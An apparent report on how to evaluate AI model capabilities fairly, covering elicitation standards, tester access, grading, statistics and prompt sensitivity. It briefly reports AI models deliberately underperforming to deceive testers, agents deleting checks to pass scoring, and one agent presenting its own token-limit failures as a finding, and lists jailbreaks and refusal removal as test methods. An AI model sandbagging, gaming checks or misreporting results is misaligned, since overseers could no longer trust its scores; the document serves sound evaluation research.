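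How much each reason matters depends on the case. Modification matters most when a company is about to publish the weights. For a well-guarded model without a public fine-tuning service, the main reason is the number and ingenuity of its users. The worry about cheating gives an outside tester a reason to put in the effort, but it matters less when a company tests its own model for its own information.

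At a minimum, METR expects the tester to give the model basic training in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent, and to supply the best available scaffold. It doesn't expect the tester to do everything that anyone might ever do. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the best-performing one counts. The tester then makes allowances for failures that a little more work would probably fix. Finally, the tester states that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and ideally another team tries to prove them wrong. METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation by this method when it published them.

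This standard suits irreversible decisions and claims that a model is *unable* to do something dangerous. It would not help the bank much. Testers would also find it hard to know when they have met it, because "plausible" has no clear boundary. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to get close to the most that a well-motivated actor could achieve.

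### What the European code and the companies' policies require

Companies that sign the European code must use elicitation techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming. They must also "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" and "match the expected use context", so the code combines the attacker's conditions with those of the model's expected users. The code's glossary sets a still higher standard. It defines elicitation as work that helps to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained", which is close to METR's aim.

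The code defines "model" to include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safety measures, and the versions in wide use. A company therefore can't meet its commitments by testing only the version that refuses the most. It must also test how well its safety measures hold up under attack, which is a separate question from what the model can do without them.

Companies that don't sign the Code of Practice can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). The Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute has compared the code's wording on elicitation with what companies report doing. Its examples include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and scores that allow five attempts in tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

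The largest developers also have their own safety policies, an idea METR introduced in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. Its *Frontier Safety* page commits the company to "detect the attainment of such capability levels throughout the model lifecycle", meaning levels at which a model could pose severe risks. Whether a model is found to have reached such a level depends on how hard the testers try to elicit the capability, so the company can keep this commitment only if its elicitation is good enough.

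Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds". This is a claim about what a model can't do, even with help. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, with greater transparency and accountability among its stated aims (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since 8 July, provides for externally reviewed risk reports and has a section on the reviewers' timing and access.

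Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) treats "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound, a passage that AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* highlights. In August 2026, OpenAI applied the framework to Astra, a model it had not yet released, and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". That conclusion depends on what the tests and expert assessments failed to rule out, and testing under an ordinary user's conditions could neither establish nor refute it. Later that month, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

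### A working rule for legitimate help

A score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if the model did the work. If the tester's prompt names the faulty line in a program, the score may be far too high. Every standard of use therefore needs a limit on help. The following working rule is a summary of the guidance from METR, the AI Security Institute, the International Network and the European code, and not a quotation from any of them. Help is legitimate if:

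1. it is available to the user the claim is about;
2. it carries no part of the answer; and
3. the tester fixes it before the final test.

The availability condition generalises the practice of matching elicitation to attackers and to expected users. "Available" has to mean within the user's skill, money and usual way of working, since almost anything is available to someone with enough patience. Under this condition, testers may not give a novice an expert's prompt or withhold a free public scaffold from an attacker who would download it.

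The ban on supplying part of the answer draws on METR's distinction between general and specific information. A tester may tell the model today's date or how its tools work, because the same text could go into the prompt for every task. If the model fails because it lacks a hint that only one task needs, METR treats this as a real failure.

The task determines what counts as part of the answer. If a public security bulletin has already named the faulty file, attackers know the name, so the query should include it. The claim should then be that the model can exploit a published flaw, which is weaker than claiming it can find an unknown one.

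Expert users are a harder case because their corrections can supply part of the answer. For example, a chemist might tell the model that its third step is wrong. Chemists can give this help in real use, but a test that includes it measures the chemist and the model together. To find out what the model contributed, the tester has to compare people's results with and without the model, as the AI Security Institute does in its studies of human uplift.

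The International Network says testers should adjust prompts and settings on different tasks from those that produce the final score, and calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. The AI Security Institute registers its elicitation procedure in advance, except for the final prompts, which its staff tune only after they get access to the model.

Real attackers settle nothing in advance and keep trying until something works. The tester can let the model make repeated attempts too, with whatever feedback the attacker would get, as long as the tester settles this procedure beforehand. The rule only prevents the tester from choosing settings to fit the peculiarities of the final tasks. METR makes an exception for bugs, refusals and similar failures with an easy general remedy, which testers may repair during the final test. A tester who wants to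 use this exception should say in advance which kinds of repair it covers.

### One task, three verdicts

A test might have 25 small programs and 25 large ones, each with a hidden security flaw. The model has to find the flaw and write an input that crashes the program. The tester decides in advance that 15 successes out of 25 will count as being able to do the task.

The tester wants to make claims about three kinds of user. The first is an ordinary customer of the developer's chatbot. The second is a criminal group of three competent programmers who have €10,000 and a month, and can reach the model only through its public interface. The third is anyone who obtains the model's weights and makes a plausible effort to improve it. The scores below are invented.

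| | Ordinary customer | Criminal group | Anyone with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for the flaw | Legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| Public scaffold with debugging tools | Not legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| Published jailbreak | Not legitimate | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| Retraining to remove refusals | Not legitimate | Not legitimate | Legitimate |
| Hint that names the faulty file | Not legitimate | Not legitimate | Not legitimate |
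| Prompt rewritten to fit the final tasks | Not legitimate | Not legitimate | Not legitimate |
| Small programs solved, of 25 | 1 | 18 | 24 |
| Large programs solved, of 25 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Verdict | Cannot do it | Can do it for small programs only | Can do it for both sizes |

The three verdicts are compatible, and each supports a different decision. The developer can accurately tell its customers that the chatbot is no use for finding security flaws. It should also monitor the public interface for groups like the one in the middle column, and it has a good reason not to publish the weights. But it can't cite the ordinary customer's score of 1 in 50 as evidence that the weights are harmless.

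A tester can also serve several readers by reporting results under a range of conditions. For example, OpenAI's preview report on GPT-5.6 shows how scores change with the amount of reasoning the model does. A reader with a particular user in mind can then find the scores for the amount of reasoning that user could afford.

### What access an outside tester needs

To test the product as shipped, a tester needs little more than an ordinary account or, before release, an account on a version with the final system prompt and filters. But limits on the number of requests may prevent the tester from collecting enough results for statistical significance, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

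To stand in for a skilled user, the tester also needs control over the system prompt, settings and tools. Talking to people who already know the model well helps. The AI Security Institute considers it important to have regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators, including about which elicitation techniques work.

Testing what a malicious actor could do with a model requires a way to tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. The institute asks for a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the training that makes it decline harmful requests, and for the ability to switch safeguards on and off. This lets the tester measure both what the model can do without safeguards and how much work it takes to get past them. If the attacker could retrain the model, the tester must be able to as well.

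METR's standard demands the most, since even its minimum includes fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access:

- *Black-box* access lets testers send inputs and read outputs, and may include a helpful-only version.
- *Grey-box* access adds such things as fine-tuning on the tester's own data and the probabilities the model gives to tokens.
- *White-box* access opens up the network's internal workings in full and lets testers define their own training objective, which can uncover abilities that tests of inputs and outputs miss entirely.

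They match these levels, together with increasing amounts of information about the model, to three phrases in the European code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. If they are right, a tester with only black-box access will struggle to meet the code's minimum, which is state-of-the-art elicitation.

Testers can also be short of time. The code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. They think that testers with three weeks or less usually can't build custom scaffolds or repeat failed tests. The AI Security Institute estimates that its light, automated tests take a few days and give low confidence that the results represent the most the model can do, while its most thorough tests can take several weeks.

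Companies have reasons to limit testers' access. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and token probabilities can reveal details of the network's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled interface or on site. Longer tests are also a problem because the developer may change the model before releasing it. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on a similar model that is available earlier, though it is unclear how similar the two would have to be.

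Testers also need some protection. Under the code, a company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the tester's express permission, because it could use them to train the next version to do well, or badly, on the same tasks.

Several companies have so far voluntarily given outsiders access before release, according to Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Testers often have to accept whatever access they are offered and limit their claims accordingly. Someone who spent a week sending prompts to the finished product can report that the model failed under those conditions, but not whether a criminal group with a month and a good scaffold would also fail.

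## Defining success on the task

Before the first run, the tester with the 50 flawed programs decided that small and large programs would represent software in general, that a crash would count as a success, and that 15 successes out of 25 would be enough. Different choices could have led to a different verdict on the same model, so the tester needs a reason for each choice.

### What stands for the task

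Mathematical reasoning is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that cannot be measured directly, as height can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models. A test has *construct validity* to the degree that its scores are evidence about the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands for it, and a metric. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to school word problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the key.

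A benchmark can easily measure something narrower than its name suggests. AIME is a school mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME results would not predict how a model does with larger numbers. A tester who reports the score as "mathematics" claims too much, and "competition problems with convenient numbers" would be a more accurate description.

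The underlying problem is choosing a representative sample of the task. For two-digit addition, a tester can list all 8,100 pairs and draw 200 at random, but nobody has a list of all software bugs. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12 per cent took their items exclusively from readily accessible data. A tester can do better by first dividing bugs into categories, for example by programming language, program size and type of fault, and then drawing some from each.

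A benchmark may also measure something quite different from what its designers intended. One way to check is to compare how benchmarks rank the same models. Tests of the same ability should produce similar rankings (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and correlated the rankings for every pair of benchmarks. BBQ is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy ranking was closer to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A higher BBQ score may therefore show mainly that a new model reasons better. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report in recent commercial releases.

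The results for capabilities are harder to interpret. Model rankings on benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as rankings on benchmarks for the same capability. Desai and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may not separate these abilities well. But model size could also explain the correlations, because the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models usually beat small ones at nearly everything. Similarly, in a group of people aged 4 to 40, spelling scores would correlate with long-jump distances because adults usually do better than young children at both.

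*Ecological validity* is the relevance of a test to real-world settings. A bug-fixing test might be good evidence about debugging but lack ecological validity if every crash report in it lists the exact steps that cause the crash, while real users write reports like "calendar broken again". Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks.

Even an expensive benchmark can fall short of realism. OpenAI built GDPval from realistic job tasks with the help of hundreds of experts. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval shortly after the benchmark's release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. The essay attributes this gap to the need for tasks that testers can run and score quickly, which favours "clean" tasks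 with a definite end. Muted economic effects are weak evidence for this explanation, since firms may also be slow to adopt a tool that works. Epoch AI went on to watch models attempt real work, which is a more direct check.

### Which outputs count

For computer code, the tester can often run the output and see whether it works. This method is objective, but it can't be used for mortgage advice. Comparing outputs with an answer key is fast and repeatable, but its value depends on how well the key reflects the quality that matters. Human experts can judge complex work, but they are slow and expensive. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) describes these trade-offs and counts the choice of judge among the most consequential decisions in a test's design. A language model can also act as judge, applying experts' written guidance to thousands of answers.

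Graders need guidance that fits the question. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how the AI Security Institute writes it. If an answer must mention two of five points to pass, the question has to ask for two. If the question asks only for the prime minister's name, the guidance should contain only the name, because an automated grader may mark down an answer that omits the election date. The institute's staff usually do two or three rounds of answering and revising before finalising a set of questions.

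Their graders can also mark an answer as partially correct. Partial credit helps track whether a model is getting close to success, but it isn't a success rate. Suppose a report has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 95 per cent chance of meeting each one. Its average partial score is 95 per cent, but only 36 per cent of its reports meet all 20. The gap can be even wider in real results. On a benchmark of 91 knowledge-work tasks, Claude Fable 5 came first but fully solved just 3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The stronger models typically met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. Testers who publish an average partial score should publish the share of fully solved tasks next to it.

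An automated grader needs testing too. For each new AI system, the institute typically has experts grade 50 answers per set of questions and compares their grades with the automated ones. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The result is usually between 0.75 and 0.90. Carro and colleagues advise against using a grader from the same family as the tested model, because models tend to favour their own family's outputs. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found no such favouritism in their tests, possibly because the detailed guidance leaves less room for the grader's own preferences.

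### False successes and false failures

If the fix for a bug is public, a model may succeed by recalling it from memory. To prevent this, the tester can use unpublished bugs, or alter a known one so that the memorised fix no longer works. Shortcuts are a particular problem in multiple-choice tests, where a model can find the right option by ruling out the others. This is one reason the AI Security Institute relies more on open-ended questions.

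An agent may also be able to tamper with the scoring, for example by deleting the check that its repair should pass. Steunebrink (2026) reports in *How to Create a Benchmark* that audits of widely used agent benchmarks frequently find exploitable test software, incomplete checks and contaminated data. One remedy Steunebrink proposes is to test the scorer with control submissions before testing any model. For the calendar bug, the tester could submit the original program, a copy of it with the failing check deleted, and the human programmer's repair, then confirm that only the human repair passes.

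An incomplete check can pass failed work even when the model doesn't cheat. In a February 2026 trial by Epoch AI, a researcher asked the coding agent Claude Code to rebuild an interactive web page for a complex economic model. The agent produced a working website with controls and graphs, but some features were missing and many of its predictions differed vastly from the original's. The researcher, who knew what the numbers should look like, judged it unusable. A scorer that tested only whether the page loaded and the controls responded would have passed it.

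False failures often come from the format of the answer. About a fifth of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review require a structured format, such as JSON, which can be difficult for a model to produce. They recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries, so that a missing bracket doesn't count as a failure to reason. Overly rigid graders can also cause false failures. If the check for the calendar bug requires a specific error message, it will reject a correct fix that words the message differently.

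Testers, whether human or AI, can also cause failures through their own settings and mistake them for limits of the model being tested. In an October 2026 case described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models as part of a research task. It set the token budget so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return any answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

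It helps to record "no answer" separately from "wrong answer", as the AI Security Institute does. Suppose 22 of 100 runs hit the limit without an answer and 60 of the other 78 are correct. The score is 60 per cent of all runs and 77 per cent of the finished ones. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the model's ability, because runs on the hardest questions may have hit the limit most often. The tester should raise the limit and repeat the 22 unfinished runs.

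### How often the model must succeed

The success rate a model needs depends on the consequences of a failure and whether anyone will notice it. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to repair a bug, or 10 minutes to review a repair that a model proposes. If the model succeeds with probability p, trying it first takes an average of 10 + 60(1 − p) minutes, which is less than 60 whenever p is above one sixth. Even a model that fails four times out of five saves this programmer an average of two minutes per bug, provided the review catches every bad repair.

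A bank can't rely on its customers to catch a chatbot's errors about mortgages, because they can't review the answers. If the chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month and gets 99 per cent right, it gives 100 wrong answers a month. For a routine product task like this, the tester should measure the success rate on the first attempt and set a high threshold, perhaps the accuracy of the bank's own staff.

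When even a rare success would be harmful, the threshold should be near zero. An attacker who can easily try again doesn't need a reliable model. At a success rate of 1 per cent, 100 independent attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The tester should therefore estimate how many attempts attackers could make and use that number to work out the highest tolerable success rate.

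### What repeated attempts show

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 0.2 probability of success on each of five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The chance that all five succeed is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The model can probably do the task at least once in five attempts, but it is far too unreliable to depend on.

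The 67 per cent applies to a task on which the model succeeds 20 per cent of the time. It doesn't follow from an average success rate of 20 per cent over many tasks, because the average doesn't show how the successes are distributed across the tasks. The table shows three models that each average 20 per cent over 100 tasks, with five attempts at each task.

| Success rate per attempt | Expected tasks solved at least once | Expected tasks solved all five times |
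|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent on every task | 67 | 0.03 |
| 50 per cent on 40 tasks, zero on 60 | 39 | 1.25 |
| 100 per cent on 20 tasks, zero on 80 | 20 | 20 |

More attempts can help one model a great deal and another not at all, even when both have the same average success rate. A tester who reports only the average can't tell a reader which of these models they have.

Failures need similar care. Suppose a model fails 30 independent attempts out of 30. Its true success rate may still be above zero, and the tester can calculate how far above by finding the rate at which 30 straight failures would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

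(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

If a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would expect 95 successes. When every attempt fails, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of attempts. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes 299 attempts without a success. The same calculation applies to reliability, since 30 successes out of 30 show only that the true rate is probably at least 90.5 per cent.

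These limits assume that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Thirty runs of one task set a limit for that task alone. Suppose a tester instead runs six randomly chosen tasks five times each, and all 30 runs fail. If the model either always or never solves a given task, those 30 failures provide only as much information as six. The upper limit for the share of such tasks the model can solve is then 39 per cent.

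A middling score is uncertain too. In the example of the flawed programs, a model that solved 15 of the 25 would have passed, but the 95 per cent interval for its true rate runs from about 41 to 77 per cent. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### When the best of many attempts counts

Some tests give a model several attempts at each task and count the best one. This is fair if the user could pick out the right answer. A criminal group looking for a security flaw can run each proposed input and see whether the program crashes, so it loses little if 49 out of 50 inputs are useless. For the same reason, best-of-many scoring suits proofs that a computer can verify and bugs with good automatic checks.

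Scoring a model on the best of several attempts is unfair when nobody in real use could tell which attempt is best. A bank customer who gets five different answers about an early repayment charge isn't helped if one of them is correct, because only the tester has the answer key. The fair score is then the average over attempts, which the AI Security Institute usually uses for its five answers per question. If the product itself generates five answers and selects one, the tester should score the one it selects.

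Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen accept that the best attempt may be more informative under some assumptions about risk, but they warn that the gains must come from better answers and not from exploiting the grader. The danger grows with the number of attempts. If a grader wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad answers and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one of five bad answers 23 per cent of the time, and at least one of 50 bad answers 92 per cent of the time. A hopeless model would look almost perfect. (If the model gets feedback between attempts, they are no longer independent and none of these formulas apply.)

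### Epoch AI's test of real work

Epoch AI's later tests apply a demanding condition for success. The tasks are ones its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and a model has to gather context and use tools to complete them. People grade the results by hand against the standards they would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues explain that a score is the share of these standards that the output meets, and that 100 per cent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

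In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because the same work from a human would have been rejected or sent back for revision. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65 per cent of the way to automating the work, since they may have met mainly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. Hand grading also catches faults that are hard to check for automatically. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it included too much information to communicate effectively, whereas Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart.

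*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of the November round, which covered six models. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, so anyone choosing between them by the index would have expected similar work from both.

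Part of the explanation may be that an overall score can hide opposite strengths. For the slightly older versions, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but software engineering scores of 164 and 167 respectively. Another possibility is that Epoch's tasks call for kinds of judgement that few benchmarks test. The average scores can't separate these explanations, and the tasks all come from one organisation, so the gap might be smaller or larger at another.

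Whether a model succeeds also depends on the standard used. In analysing a data centre, two Claude models met the standard Hong would expect of a contractor, but not of an employee. A more generous rule, such as scoring the best of several attempts, would need a person to choose the best one, because the models tended to prefer their own output to better human work.

The choice of tasks made complete success less likely. Before publishing the October results, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

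## Which prompts and sampling settings are fair

After choosing the tasks and defining success, a tester still has to word each query and choose how to turn the network's scores into text.

### What the parts of a prompt do

A model's score can depend heavily on whether the prompt includes a question. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, had models classify film reviews as positive or negative by answering "yes" or "no". On one set of reviews, a small model called OPT-IML 1.3b was right about 93 per cent of the time when the prompt contained a question such as "Do you find this movie review positive?" Without any instruction, it was right 12.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Swapping every "yes" and "no" would have raised that score to 87 per cent, so the model could evidently still tell good reviews from bad ones but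 was no longer using "yes" to mean "positive".

The distinction between attempting a task and succeeding at it helps explain why prompting techniques work. Worked examples are queries with answers, such as "12 + 25 = 37", that the tester puts before the real query. Harding and Sharadin think these examples mainly get the model to attempt the right task. With step-by-step reasoning (also called chain of thought), a model adding two numbers writes out the units, the carry and the tens before the total. On their view, this raises the chance that an attempt at the sum succeeds, but doesn't affect whether the model makes one.

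There is some evidence for both claims. Earlier research that Leidinger and colleagues review suggests that worked examples help even when their answers are wrong, apparently because they show the format and the range of possible answers. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models on seven benchmarks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average score from 61.4 to 66.2 per cent. Software that also searched for the best examples and instructions raised it only to 66.3. The examples probably added little because these models already recognised the task.

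But the two functions can overlap. An example with a full written solution can teach a method as well as identify the task. In another result that Leidinger and colleagues cite, adding "Let's think step by step" made GPT-3, an older model, score much worse on tests of bias and toxicity. That looks more like a change in what the model was attempting than in its skill.

Newer models have a reasoning mode that makes it unnecessary to ask for reasoning in the prompt. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, with reasoning on and off. Turning it off lowered Claude's score from 97.9 to 95.4 per cent and GPT-5's from 98.8 to 95.5, which means GPT-5 made almost four times as many errors.

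The effect of a system prompt is harder to predict. In *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares children with models that process images, an "expert" system prompt raised one model's score on a set of reasoning puzzles by 12.7 points but lowered the score of a smaller model from the same family by 20.3 points.

### Whether models have become less sensitive

Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed only the separators, capital letters and spacing in prompts. In an extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, differed by up to 76 points between formats, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points across 53 tasks, though its largest was 56. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions for 20 models on 39 tasks and found that both the models' scores and their ranking changed, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). He and colleagues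 (2024) compared four formats on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that no format was always best. GPT-4, the stronger model, was less sensitive to the format but still affected by it, according to the summary in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026).

Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. On multiple-choice questions, many testers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options without looking at what it would write. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried 12 prompts on a benchmark of school science questions. With the usual scoring, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 points across the prompts. When a second language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

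A stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Human graders checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 graduate-level science questions under all 12 prompts. The answers were all correct or all incorrect for only 52 per cent of the questions. The prompts therefore affected which questions the model got right, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out. If a model judges the answers, its prompt can matter too. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording a judge's instructions changed its verdicts more than running it again did.

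Ku tested stronger models on law school questions with three prompts. One asked only for the answer, another assigned the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and the third demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 per cent with all three, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8 and 98.0. The questions may have been too easy for these models for the prompt to matter much. But two small models that scored around 60 per cent also varied by no more than 1.5 points, so high scores can't be the whole explanation.

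In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found more sensitivity when they altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways meant to preserve the meaning. The table shows how many points each model lost under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
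| Typos, extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Stray characters before or after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

These figures somewhat overstate the effect of the changes. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so random variation between runs counts as sensitivity, and picking the most harmful change of each type partly selects for runs where the model scored low by chance. On the other hand, GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and its tidy prose may have made the questions easier.

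For strong models, sensitivity to ordinary rewording has fallen a great deal since the early studies, at least in average scores. GPT-5's result may be due to the minimal reasoning setting, since Aali and colleagues found that the choice of prompt mattered less once models reasoned step by step. Sensitivity to typos has fallen much less, which matters for products such as the bank's chatbot, whose customers often misspell their questions. Close rankings also remain fragile, as a single type of change altered the order of the models in 63 per cent of Romanou and colleagues' comparisons. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both date from 2025, and their successors may be less sensitive to changes in the prompt.

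### Temperature and repeated runs

Even with a fixed prompt, the score depends on how the software draws tokens. Besides the temperature, testers often set a value called top-p. At a top-p of 0.9, the software draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the probability. A seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines which of these tokens the software draws.

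*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects on nine small open models that solve mathematics problems. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 changed accuracy by up to 15 points, and varying top-p changed it by up to 8. Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but made scores less stable. Running the same test on different computers changed the score by up to 8 points.

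Seeds matter most on short tests. The 2024 AIME competition set has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Over ten seeds, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so a single run could easily give 24 or 33. Developers had trained this model further to make three models called Open-RS, and had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on such benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the three models, which averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 per cent on the AIME problems, and found no statistically significant improvement.

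Larger models often answer more consistently. In Ku's study, GPT-5 gave the same answer five times out of five on 93 per cent of the questions, while a small DeepSeek model did so on 35 per cent. Testers can't rely on fixing the seed to get consistent answers, because most providers of commercial models offer no seed setting, and even where one is available, it doesn't guarantee the same output, as *ReasonBENCH* (2025) explains. They have to repeat the test instead, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks.

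They also recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model and then keeping them the same across tasks. This is sensible for testing what a model can do, but for claims about a product, the fair settings are the ones its users will get.

### Average, best or worst

Suppose a bank wants a model to sort incoming letters among four departments. The tester writes five prompts, modelled on the five variants in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), and tries each on the same 200 letters. The bank has decided in advance how it will use the result. If the model scores 90 per cent or above, it will sort letters unsupervised. Between 70 and 90 per cent, a clerk will check its choices. Below 70 per cent, the bank won't use it. The scores in this example are invented.

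| Prompt | Correct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Which department should handle this letter?", after the letter | 80% | |
| The list of departments and the question, before the letter | 76% | |
| Three sorted letters as examples, then the new one | 88% | |
| "Think step by step, then name the department" | 92% | |
| The letter, then only "The department is:" | 54% | |
| **Best prompt** | 92% | Sort unsupervised |
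| **Average** | 78% | Sort with a clerk checking |
| **Worst prompt** | 54% | Do not use |

The right verdict again depends on who will write the prompts. If the bank's software will send the same prompt with every letter, the verdict should be based on the best result, provided it can be repeated on new letters.

If clerks will type their own requests, an average tells the bank more, but it should reflect how often people use each kind of prompt. The plain average gives the bare "The department is:" a fifth of the weight. If only one request in a hundred looks like that and the other four are equally common, the expected score is about 84 per cent. (The theory that treats each wording as a shift in the score faces the same problem when it has to say which variations are natural.)

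The worst result is useful if the bank wants to promise every clerk a minimum standard, but it is easy to abuse because a tester can always lower it by adding a more unusual prompt. The best result has the opposite weakness, since adding prompts can only raise it. Neither result is very informative unless the tester reports how many prompts they used and how they chose them. *EvalSafetyGap* calls for reporting this number along with the exact template, the sampling settings, the order of the items and the rule for combining the scores.

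### One prompt for all models or the best for each

HELM, a framework behind several public leaderboards, gives every model the same prompt. Harding and Sharadin report that its developers acknowledged that other prompts would produce better results and might change the ranking, but regarded prompts as "user behaviour". This view has some merit, because scores obtained by searching for each model's ideal prompt partly measure the searcher's skill, and a model that needs an odd phrasing is less convenient to use.

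Harding and Sharadin reply that this confuses what a model can do with what its users can do. They draw on Firestone (2020), who argued that when researchers compare humans with animals or machines, the same conditions can hold back one subject more than another. A test with right-handed scissors, for example, doesn't fairly compare how well a left-handed and a right-handed child can cut. To compare abilities, the tester should give each child suitable scissors and each model a suitable prompt.

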